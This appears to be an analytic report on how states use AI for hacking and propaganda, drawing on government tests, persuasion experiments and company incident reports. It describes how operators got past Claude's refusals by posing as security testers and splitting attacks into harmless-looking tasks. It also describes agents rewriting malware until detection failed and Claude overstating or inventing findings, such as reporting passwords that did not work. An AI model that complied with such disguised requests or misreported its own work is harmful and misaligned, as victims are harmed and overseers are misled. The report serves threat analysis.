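Zero Energy's computers had automatic protection, but nobody was monitoring them. An important real target has staff who investigate alarms and can cut off an intruder. AISI had also switched off one Windows protection that worked badly on its test equipment, and the software lacked the most recent security updates. An error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

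Many real networks may be easier to enter than Zero Energy, which had no real users and none of the old machines and forgotten accounts that accumulate in a working organization. AISI also thinks the models could have done better with larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide. However, the test network was small and was entirely on the company's premises, while most organizations depend on cloud services. The test does not show how the models would do against cloud services.

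For coercion, the test's most serious gap is probably that it had no defenders. An attacker loses nothing by rushing when nobody responds to alarms, so the test revealed little about the trade-offs in Maschmeyer's trilemma. The fifteen hours cannot be compared directly with the months that Sandworm needed for the Ukrainian blackouts, because Sandworm had to learn to operate the grid's machinery, while the models in Zero Energy only had to gain control of office computers. The models did not have to stay hidden for months, damage anything, or keep the damage within limits that a government had set.

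The models also ran without the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests that try to trick it into helping, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An ordinary customer would therefore get much less out of the model than AISI did, and OpenAI monitors accounts that it considers risky. Safeguards are a weaker barrier to governments, because some have capable AI companies of their own and any of them can run an open-weight model.

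AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so this uplift remains unknown, but it must vary greatly between attackers. A novice could not have broken into Zero Energy without the models, so for a novice nearly the whole result is uplift. A leading intelligence service already employs people who can break into a network like this, so it mainly gains time and the freedom to use those people elsewhere.

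### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models let a state avoid both safeguards and the developer's monitoring. The best ones are worse at hacking than the best closed models, but the gap has narrowed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in mid-2026 that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

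The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI then tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The table combines the results in CAISI (2026) with AISI's earlier results.

| Model | Released | Weights | Average progress on The Last Ones (32 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 17 |
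| Most capable US models | By July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 |

The open-weight model Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. By then the best closed models were completing it in six or seven of ten attempts. On a separate test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, the best closed models took full control of the target in about 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. An open-weight model can apparently match a closed model's rare success quite soon, but takes longer to match its reliability. A state that needs an operation to work on a particular day cares more about reliability than about occasional success.

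Open-weight models are also much cheaper, but even a large number of cheap attempts may be worth nothing if they all fail. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, which did not get far into the network. On simpler tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The cheaper model therefore saves money on routine work, which makes up a good part of any hacking campaign.

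#### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skill of its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks the model learned from by trial and error. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on Reuters, Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capability.

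Removing the material had a modest effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version 81 percent, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3 percent. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of the skill must come from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

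Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so an attacker who wanted the most capable open-weight model could choose a competitor's. Someone with enough skill and data could also train the missing material back into Kimi. Moonshot says Kimi remains behind the best closed models, but its in-house score cannot be converted into months of lag on AISI's scale.

### Attackers, defenders and the race to patch

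Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws and repair them. AISI had several models look for flaws in a copy of its own research platform for two weeks. Its staff fixed several real problems as a result, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Software makers now do this on a far larger scale. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

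A security patch protects only those who install it, and publishing it helps attackers find the flaw it fixes, so an organization that delays can be in more danger than before. AI shortens the time organizations have to install patches. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged organizations to install them within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Moving that quickly is hard for a power company that has to test each update before installing it on working equipment.

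Old equipment may never get a fix because its maker has stopped issuing them or no longer exists. Horne's warning was mainly about these long-tolerated weaknesses, which attackers can now find in bulk. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames them on years of "tech on the cheap". AI did not create these weaknesses, but it may end the protection they had when few skilled people had time to look for them.

Large organizations are harder to defend because they have more exposed systems. If each system has a 99 percent chance of being up to date, an organization with 10 of them has about a 90 percent chance that all are. With 500 systems, the chance is less than 1 percent. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that defenders may also be unable to afford the best AI for everything they own, while attackers can afford to use it on whichever part they choose.

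Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI helps attackers more than defenders for now because attackers can use it more freely. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon started from security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Better AI helps with technical problems immediately, but it does less for a hospital whose managers cannot agree on when to shut down the patient records system for an update. Attackers also face few consequences if their AI agents break things, whereas a defender's agent that breaks the network causes the kind of damage it was meant to prevent.

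*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collected nine standard arguments that favor attackers and nine that favor defenders, and concluded that AI would strengthen some on each side. For example, defenders can redesign their networks and monitor all activity on them, while attackers can choose the target and the moment. A state may be able to coerce a rival even if AI doesn't favor attackers overall, because it can often choose a poorly defended target.

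### Persuasion in randomized experiments

Influence campaigns depend on persuasion, which researchers can test directly on people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports three experiments involving nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models argued for assigned positions in written conversations of about nine minutes, and the researchers compared participants' opinions afterward with those of a control group.

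The average version of the chatbot moved opinions by about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The most persuasive version moved them by about 16, and by 26 among people who were initially opposed. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short written message on the same issue. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained. A lasting shift of three or four points is large for political persuasion.

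Personalization and model size mattered less than many people had feared. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, and larger models were only somewhat more persuasive than small ones. Extra training for persuasion mattered more, raising the effect by up to 51 percent, and the choice of instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. The best instruction told the model to pack its argument with facts and evidence, but the added claims were often wrong. The researchers checked more than 466,000 claims and found that methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

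The result about training is probably the most important one for a state. The training made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of 2024, so a government would not need the latest models or any company's permission to build a persuasive chatbot.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in Nature the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues also found effects on voting preferences. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the usual effect of television advertisements. In Canada and Poland, which held elections in 2025, the shift among opposing voters was about 10 points. Voters there had probably heard less about their candidates than Americans, who had been hearing about Donald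 Trump for years. Chatbots that had to argue without facts were much less persuasive.

These experiments compare AI with no message or an ordinary message, but a propaganda agency already has human writers. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), by Josh Goldstein and colleagues, compared GPT-3, a model from 2020, with human writers, using articles from real covert campaigns by foreign states. Among Americans who read no article, 24 percent agreed with an article's main claim. Agreement rose to 47 percent among those who read the original and to 44 percent among those who read GPT-3's version. Even that early model almost matched the human writers, so it would have saved an agency labor without making its propaganda more persuasive.

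### From a paid conversation to an indifferent public

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money, and they read what the chatbot wrote. A foreign government has to find an audience, and people can scroll past its message. Suppose a conversation moves opinions by 10 points, but only one in 200 people in the target population ever has one. The average shift across the population is 0.05 points, and if 40 percent of it lasts a month, 0.02 points remain. Doubling the audience would have the same effect on this average as doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness, but finding the audience may be harder.

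Voters in an election also hear from rival parties, journalists and friends for months, rather than from one side for nine minutes as participants do. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero. Many of those messages would probably have looked effective in a survey taken minutes later.

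In a 2025 study of chatbots and democratic societies, Zhongren Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of reaching people in their estimates of what persuasion costs. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional campaign methods. The saving is much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing because most of the money is spent on getting people's attention. They also judged that campaigns could reach large numbers of people much more easily with traditional methods.

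This obstacle would be smaller if people came to the chatbot themselves. People increasingly ask AI assistants about politics, and a state that could shape a popular assistant's answers would already have an audience. The experiments suggest that such influence could be substantial, although none tested an assistant that people had chosen and come to trust.

### Cheaper tools and the decision to use them

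How much a state saves depends on how much of an operation's cost was labor that AI can replace. In a hypothetical $1 million operation where AI cuts the cost of hacking labor by 90 percent, the total falls by 72 percent if that labor originally cost $800,000, but by only 18 percent if it cost $200,000. The rest of the budget might go to spies, equipment to rehearse on, or experts in how a particular power station works.

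Skilled labor does seem to be the main limit in some places, such as US Cyber Command, according to Neslony. It explains less about Russia's restraint toward NATO members, where fear of retaliation also seems to matter. It may not be the main limit on influence campaigns either, because governments could already hire people cheaply to write posts and had more trouble getting anyone to read them.

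In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but thinks it unlikely to change their goals. The timing of events in 2026 is consistent with attackers' use of AI following its abilities only loosely. In early November, months after models became able to find flaws in large numbers, experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs partly to cheap open-weight models and said the weaknesses being exploited were not new. Both observations can be true, because attackers may have used AI for intrusions they would have attempted anyway.

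Criminals should respond to cheaper hacking more readily than governments seeking concessions, because a thief gains from any extra victim who pays. A government that wants a concession has to believe that one more attack will help bring it about, and past operations rarely did. Cheaper hacking does little to improve those odds unless it also does more harm. It gives governments much more reason to expand espionage, because stolen documents are useful whether or not the victim gives way.

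## State hacking with AI agents as companies have observed it

Most public evidence about states' use of AI agents comes from companies that sell AI models or security software. Their reports describe intrusions into working networks, which controlled tests can only imitate. In September 2025 a Chinese group used agents against about 30 organizations, and in October 2026 another used them against more than 200 in 11 days. The operations investigators have linked to a state were mostly espionage, and none is known to have forced a government to make concessions.

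### One operator, many intrusions

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it calls GTG-1002 was hacking with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the group to the Chinese state but gives no grounds. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins, and in the ten days after the discovery it banned the accounts it identified.

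The hackers chose the targets, and their software divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. The copies mapped networks, looked for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The hackers stepped in only for larger decisions, such as whether to begin a break-in or which data to take. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the hackers claimed to be testing defenses for legitimate security firms, and each task looked harmless by itself.

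Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in this campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. At ten minutes of review for every four hours of Claude's work, one operator could in theory run 24 intrusions at once. With an hour of review, the number would fall to four. Checking mattered because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery.

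The group relied mostly on free security-testing tools and wrote little malware of its own, which suggests that AI mainly saved labor. A well-funded state group could have hired people to run the same tools, but it would have needed many people to attack so many targets at once.

Outside researchers were skeptical. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as addresses and file names that let other companies look for the same hackers. He expected existing defenses to catch the free tools. Dan Tentler, another researcher, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Anthropic corrected an error in its announcement, which had first put the attack's speed at thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says thousands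 of requests, often several per second.

These criticisms leave the details of the case uncertain, but the general pattern is better supported. In 2026 the security company CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from a different Chinese group whose operators divided the work with AI agents in much the same way.

### Malware that AI agents rebuild

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that the company calls GTG-20006. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports that link the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly ministries, embassies, military bodies and defense companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

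The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They also took mail from at least eight organizations that used a cloud email service and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. To reach some targets indirectly, they broke into companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels.

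The group used AI at every stage, from listing people to deceive to organizing hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People mostly adjusted the agents' written instructions. Most unusually, the agents checked whether security products recognized the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. The group then put the new version into use.

This shifts work onto defenders. A security company that learns to recognize a piece of malware can protect all its customers at once, while the hackers may need weeks of skilled programming to replace it. Suppose defenders take 10 days to recognize each new version, and the hackers then take 30 days to build the next. The malware escapes detection for 10 of every 40 days, or 25 percent of the time.

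| Time to recognize a new version | Time to build the next | Share of the time the malware goes undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 30 days | 25 percent |
| 10 days | 2.4 hours | 99 percent |
| 1 day | 2.4 hours | 91 percent |
| 48 minutes | 2.4 hours | 25 percent |

In this invented example, defenders who use AI to work ten times faster recover very little of what they lost. To recover all of it, they would have to recognize each version within 48 minutes.

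Anthropic says that attackers can stay ahead of detection by having agents rewrite their malware, "at least in theory". Rewriting the code defeats only defenses that recognize code. The malware still has to copy files and send them somewhere, and defenders can watch for that behavior. The agents also have to find out that a product has recognized the malware, so a security company might do better to hide some alerts from the attacker.

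The evidence for this case is stronger than for GTG-1002. Anthropic named the malware and published indicators of compromise, and Microsoft had described the attacks through hotel networks two months earlier. But Anthropic could watch the rebuilding only because the hackers used Claude, and it would have had no such records if they had used an open-weight model.

### Artex and the growth in targets

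Artex is an AI system for penetration testing, the hacking that organizations commission to find their own weaknesses. An operator gives it a target and a goal. A planning agent chooses each step, worker agents carry it out, and all of them share a record of what they have learned. According to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), a Chinese developer published Artex in July 2026 and withdrew the source code on October 8, after other people had made more than 12,000 copies.

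Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021, began using Artex on October 17. CrowdStrike made the operation public on October 29 in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The group had targeted more than 200 organizations, and CrowdStrike traced attacks from a single control server to at least 14 countries in 11 days. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists targets including foreign ministries on several continents, telephone companies, and 19 American organizations in fields such as defense, semiconductors and nuclear energy.

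CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers were active inside nine organizations, less than 5 percent of the targets. The true number may be higher, since CrowdStrike cannot see into every network. The hackers can accept a low success rate because each attempt takes few resources, and the successes were valuable, including extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries.

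A person directed the agents and stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. The operator also supplied material from earlier thefts. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes an attack on a Greek government body in which the operator gave the agent authentication keys from a 2022 file. The victim had apparently never changed the keys, and the agent used them to read the victim's mail. An established intelligence service with an archive of stolen files may therefore gain more from the same agents than a newcomer.

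The agents ran mainly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. That would cost $140 at a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens, or $1,400 at $1 per million. Either amount is trivial for an intelligence service trying to get into a foreign ministry.

CrowdStrike concluded that Artex let a small team pursue "a wider target set than manual operations would support", without changing the group's mission. This is some of the best evidence so far that a state hacks more when hacking takes less work, because CrowdStrike had watched the same group for years before it adopted AI. But new orders from Beijing could also have lengthened the target list.

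Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) points out that CrowdStrike cited no confirmation from a government or a victim, and that the company sells the security software the hackers told their agents to avoid. However, the hackers' control server had intermittently exposed their tools and the agents' transcripts, so CrowdStrike could read what the operator asked for rather than having to infer AI's role from the speed of the attack.

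#### A tool that many groups share

Other states' hackers soon used Artex too. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including two from North Korea and the Chinese group Salt Typhoon, which American agencies blame for breaking into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. Another of the six, the Chinese group Storm-0940, used Artex in a campaign that targeted hundreds of organizations through the software company ConnectWise, according to *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026). In November, American news organizations reported that attackers had used Artex against the CIA and other intelligence agencies.

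Microsoft found that the groups used Artex to speed up work they were already doing. The tool adds no new methods of attack, as Greig (2026) explains in *Microsoft*, a news report for The Record. By default it also does nothing to hide, and it sends so many varied requests so quickly that defenders can recognize it by its pace.

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group that looks for software flaws and reports them, said that when it was attacked in September, Artex took full control of a system 12 minutes after getting in. Artex made more than 450,000 requests along the way. This is close to what Maschmeyer's trilemma predicts, since the attackers gained speed and scale but became easier to notice. A spy who only wants to copy a ministry's files may accept that tradeoff, but a saboteur who needs to remain in a power company's network until a crisis probably cannot.

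### Attacks with no known sponsor

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI carried out from beginning to end. The system, which Google calls exploit_agent, compares widely used software before and after a security patch, works out which flaw the patch fixes, and then writes and launches an attack without human involvement in the intrusion.

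Google found Russian-language comments in the code, and stolen data on the hackers' server pointed to French websites in the media, entertainment and education sectors. Google named no group or state. A Russian-speaking criminal could have written the comments, as could an intelligence officer working for Russia or another state.

Anthropic had already described GTG-1002 as the first documented large cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention, and the Dutch institute attributed the September attack to an AI agent acting autonomously. These claims to be first depend on how much human involvement each organization's definition allows. In each attack, a person presumably still built or obtained the system and started it.

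Full automation may be less useful for coercion than for crime. A system that attacks whatever is unpatched selects victims by how vulnerable they are. A government that wants a concession from France needs to hurt someone whose suffering matters to French leaders, and to stop when those leaders comply. Both are hard to do if nobody is supervising the attack.

In late November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency rather than a company, confirmed five attacks with AI agents, the first in the country. Four succeeded. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that three of the targets ran critical infrastructure. The attackers got into two of the three but caused no major disruption. The agency named neither the victims nor a sponsor, and nobody knows who was responsible. Its advisory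 mentioned Artex only as an example of such tools.

The Swiss success rate of 80 percent can't be compared directly with Vapor Panda's 5 percent because the two figures measure different things. Swiss victims reported attacks voluntarily, and they could not report failed attacks they never noticed. CrowdStrike's count is based on the attacker's own activity, so it includes the failures.

The pace is clearer in another unattributed case, in which the security company Kaspersky investigated attacks by Chinese-speaking hackers on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The hackers broke into one network by hand, explored it for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed an AI agent's remote tool, they took control of the administrators' accounts within three to four days. Zorz notes that Kaspersky did not link the attacks to any known group.

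### The race between patch and attack

In October 2026, security researchers reported two critical flaws to the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. They did so after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The maintainers released fixes on October 21. Attackers could then work backward from the fixes to find the flaws, as exploit_agent does automatically.

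The value of a fast attack depends on how slowly people install the patch. Suppose administrators fix half of the remaining vulnerable servers every three days. An attacker who has a working method after one day finds 79 percent of the servers still vulnerable, while one who takes 12 days finds 6 percent.

Attackers had little success in the first few days. Hundreds of supposed attack programs for the PHP flaws appeared online, but Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. On October 23 CrowdStrike judged that widespread attacks were unlikely at first because the flaws were difficult to exploit. By October 26 attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

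Defenders still faced disruption and extra work. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their own sites before the threat had reached them, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Security staff also had to sort a few working attack programs from hundreds of useless ones.

Google counted 22 software flaws in August 2026 that attackers had used before the software's maker knew of them, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. The rise is consistent with AI helping attackers find flaws, but the count does not separate attackers who used AI from those who did not, and better detection would also raise it.

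### What companies can and cannot see

AI companies and security companies each see only part of an operation. An AI company has records of what the hackers asked its model to do, so it can describe in detail how the hackers and the model divided the work. It knows much less about what the hackers did with other tools or what the victims lost. A security company sees the victims' networks, but it usually has to guess whether a person or an AI entered the commands.

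| Operation | Main evidence | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | The hackers' use of Claude | How Anthropic identified the sponsor, and what the hackers did outside Claude |
| GTG-20006 | The hackers' use of Claude, and Microsoft's earlier report on the hotel attacks | How much the group used other AI models |
| Vapor Panda | Transcripts from an exposed server, and activity inside nine organizations | How many of the 200 targets the group entered |
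| exploit_agent | Code and stolen data on the hackers' server | Who ran it, and for what purpose |
| Swiss cases | Reports from the victims | Who attacked, with which tools, and why |

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel activity and that its cases are not typical misuse. These cases therefore show what some hackers have done with AI, but not how many do it. Skilled groups that hide well, or that use models nobody monitors, are probably missing from them.

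Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) found that hackers most often use language models as other people do, for research and to solve technical problems. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to a language model to analyze known flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. Hackers with suspected links to Russia used AI to pad malware with harmless code before sending it to Ukrainian organizations. One program checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, apparently to look like routine administrative software.

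Adoption also varies within countries. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) found that North Korean groups were expanding their use of AI to varying degrees. Adding up the published cases would give a poor estimate of the total, because companies give the same hackers different names. CrowdStrike's Vapor Panda overlaps with a group that the security company Trend Micro calls Earth Estries, which other researchers have linked to Salt Typhoon. Some of the Artex activity that Microsoft and CrowdStrike reported separately may therefore be the work of the same people.

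Commercial interests could distort these reports in either direction. Frightening accounts of AI hacking help sell security software, and Anthropic ended its report on GTG-1002 by urging security teams to experiment with AI for defense. But Anthropic also admitted that spies had used its product for real break-ins, which a company might prefer to keep quiet. Hunt.io, which sells data on hackers' servers, investigated a Chinese-speaking operator who used commercial AI models against government and education systems in Asia. It says in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) that it informed the affected countries' national response teams before publishing. This lets governments check a company's claims, although the public seldom learns what they found.

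The evidence for Artex is the strongest, because several companies found it independently and the FBI issued its own warning. How much AI helped the hackers is much less certain. Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent is the share of the work Claude did, which doesn't measure how much more the hackers achieved than they could have without it. None of these investigations compared the hackers with a similar group working without AI.

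### Espionage, coercion and access for later use

None of the five cases includes a known demand on a government. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 stole information, and Vapor Panda broke into ministries to spy and to gain access for later use. Nobody has established the purpose of exploit_agent or the Swiss attacks. Hackers trying to stay unnoticed cannot coerce anyone in Schelling's sense, because their victims do not know what the hackers want.

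A company that monitors networks would not see a threat an ambassador delivered in private, so some coercion could be missing from the record. The known damage is slight. The Hacker News reports that Britain's cyber agency said some of the AI-assisted attacks it had seen since September had caused downtime on internet-connected services, but the agency described nothing comparable to the Ukrainian blackouts.

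Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had handed lasting access to compromised systems to other teams once it had collected what it wanted. A team with that access could keep reading mail or prepare to shut a system down. Security officials call it pre-positioning when a state enters a rival's infrastructure in peacetime so that it can cause damage in a crisis.

The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that Microsoft exposed in May 2023. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies warned that it had broken into communications, energy, transportation and water organizations in the United States and kept access to some of them for at least five years. Because many of the targets had little intelligence value, the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt physical systems during a conflict. Nobody has shown that the group needed AI for these intrusions.

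Pre-positioning can become coercive once the victim discovers it. China publicly denies any connection to Volt Typhoon. But The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials, at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but the Americans present took them as a warning. If they were right, China was using its access to influence American policy without having damaged anything. American support for Taiwan did not visibly change as a result.

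It is unclear how much of that access survives. Kristina Walter, an official at the National Security Agency, said in July 2025 that the campaign had failed because the hackers had not stayed hidden in American networks. The security company Dragos reported in February 2026 that the group was still breaking into American utilities in 2025. Both could be right, since a group that loses access can look for new ways in.

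Volt Typhoon avoided notice by using stolen accounts and the tools already on its victims' computers. Artex would be badly suited to the same job because it produces bursts of traffic. GTG-20006's methods are closer to what pre-positioning requires, because its agents monitored malware inside many networks and replaced any that defenders had learned to recognize. With agents like these, a small team could maintain access to far more power and water companies than it could by hand. Microsoft did not name Volt Typhoon among the groups using Artex, and GTG-20006 is known to have used its agents only for spying.

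## State influence campaigns that used AI

An influence campaign has to produce material, get people to see it, change what some of them believe, and turn that change into votes or policy. Generative AI helps most directly with producing material. Researchers have measured its effect on output in one real campaign, but they know much less about how it affects a campaign's reach or people's beliefs, and almost nothing about its effect on votes or policy.

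### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best-measured case is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence network. The network used it for narrative laundering, which means planting an invented story in a source that looks independent so that others will repeat it. One story claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it.

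The method is much older than AI. In *Infektion's Evolution*, Linvill and Warren (2023) compared the network with a Soviet campaign that claimed the United States had created the AIDS virus. That campaign began in 1983, when an Indian newspaper that the KGB had set up years earlier published a fake letter.

DC Weekly needed a constant supply of ordinary articles around its invented ones to look like a real news outlet. At first it copied them almost word for word from other sites. On September 20, 2023, it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 model to rewrite them with a political slant. Researchers can date the change because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including one that credited GPT-3. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared 22,889 articles from before and after the switch.

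Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that as their baseline. They could not rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, had changed at the same time.

The site also drew on a wider range of sources once it used AI. Before that, it had relied mainly on The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster, whose articles already had the slant its operators wanted. AI let them translate Russian state media and rewrite mainstream American reports in a more hostile tone.

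The researchers also measured the range of topics with a statistic called entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an article that belongs to topic i. With natural logarithms, an article on a single topic scores 0 and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which the researchers interpreted as greater diversity. But this average measures how much each article mixes topics. A site with one article about football and another about taxes would score 0, even though it covers two topics. The change in sources is therefore better evidence that the site broadened its range.

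To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site about equally credible whichever period the articles came from. This fits the earlier experiment in which GPT-3 nearly matched human propagandists. AI let the operators publish far more without an obvious loss of quality, but the study did not measure how many people read the site.

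### Russian state media and Moldova

Anthropic removed four accounts whose users prepared material for Russian state media with Claude. It groups the accounts under the name GTG-24015. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of a Russian state news organization, who used Claude to turn local news, polls and opposition politicians' posts into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. Other outlets then repeated the stories, which made them look independently confirmed.

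The editor also spread fabricated claims about Maia Sandu, Moldova's pro-European president, before the parliamentary election of September 28, 2025. The other users wrote Spanish articles for Latin America, posts for African audiences, and captions and voiceover scripts for television.

People chose the stories and the slant, and Claude did work that would otherwise have required a team of editors. The outlets already had audiences, so they did not need AI to find them. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude. One Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's text had about 2,000 views. Even if each view came from a different Moldovan voter, the post would have reached fewer than one in 1,000 of the country's roughly 3 million registered voters. Some of the material also reached RIA Novosti and television, where the audience was probably much larger,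 but Anthropic gives no figures.

### A campaign linked to Emirati officials

Anthropic linked with high confidence another operation, GTG-84002, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. It targeted the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the UAE bans, and critics of the UAE's conduct in Sudan's civil war. One person ran the operation through a Claude persona called "Deadshot", which followed the same instructions in hundreds of sessions.

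Claude wrote intelligence-style briefings and human rights reports for a front group that had copied the identity of a real Swiss organization. Claude also wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council as independent Sudanese witnesses, with instructions that neither speech mention the UAE. The operator compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on UN human rights experts who had criticized the UAE. People set the aims, chose the targets and paid for a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts.

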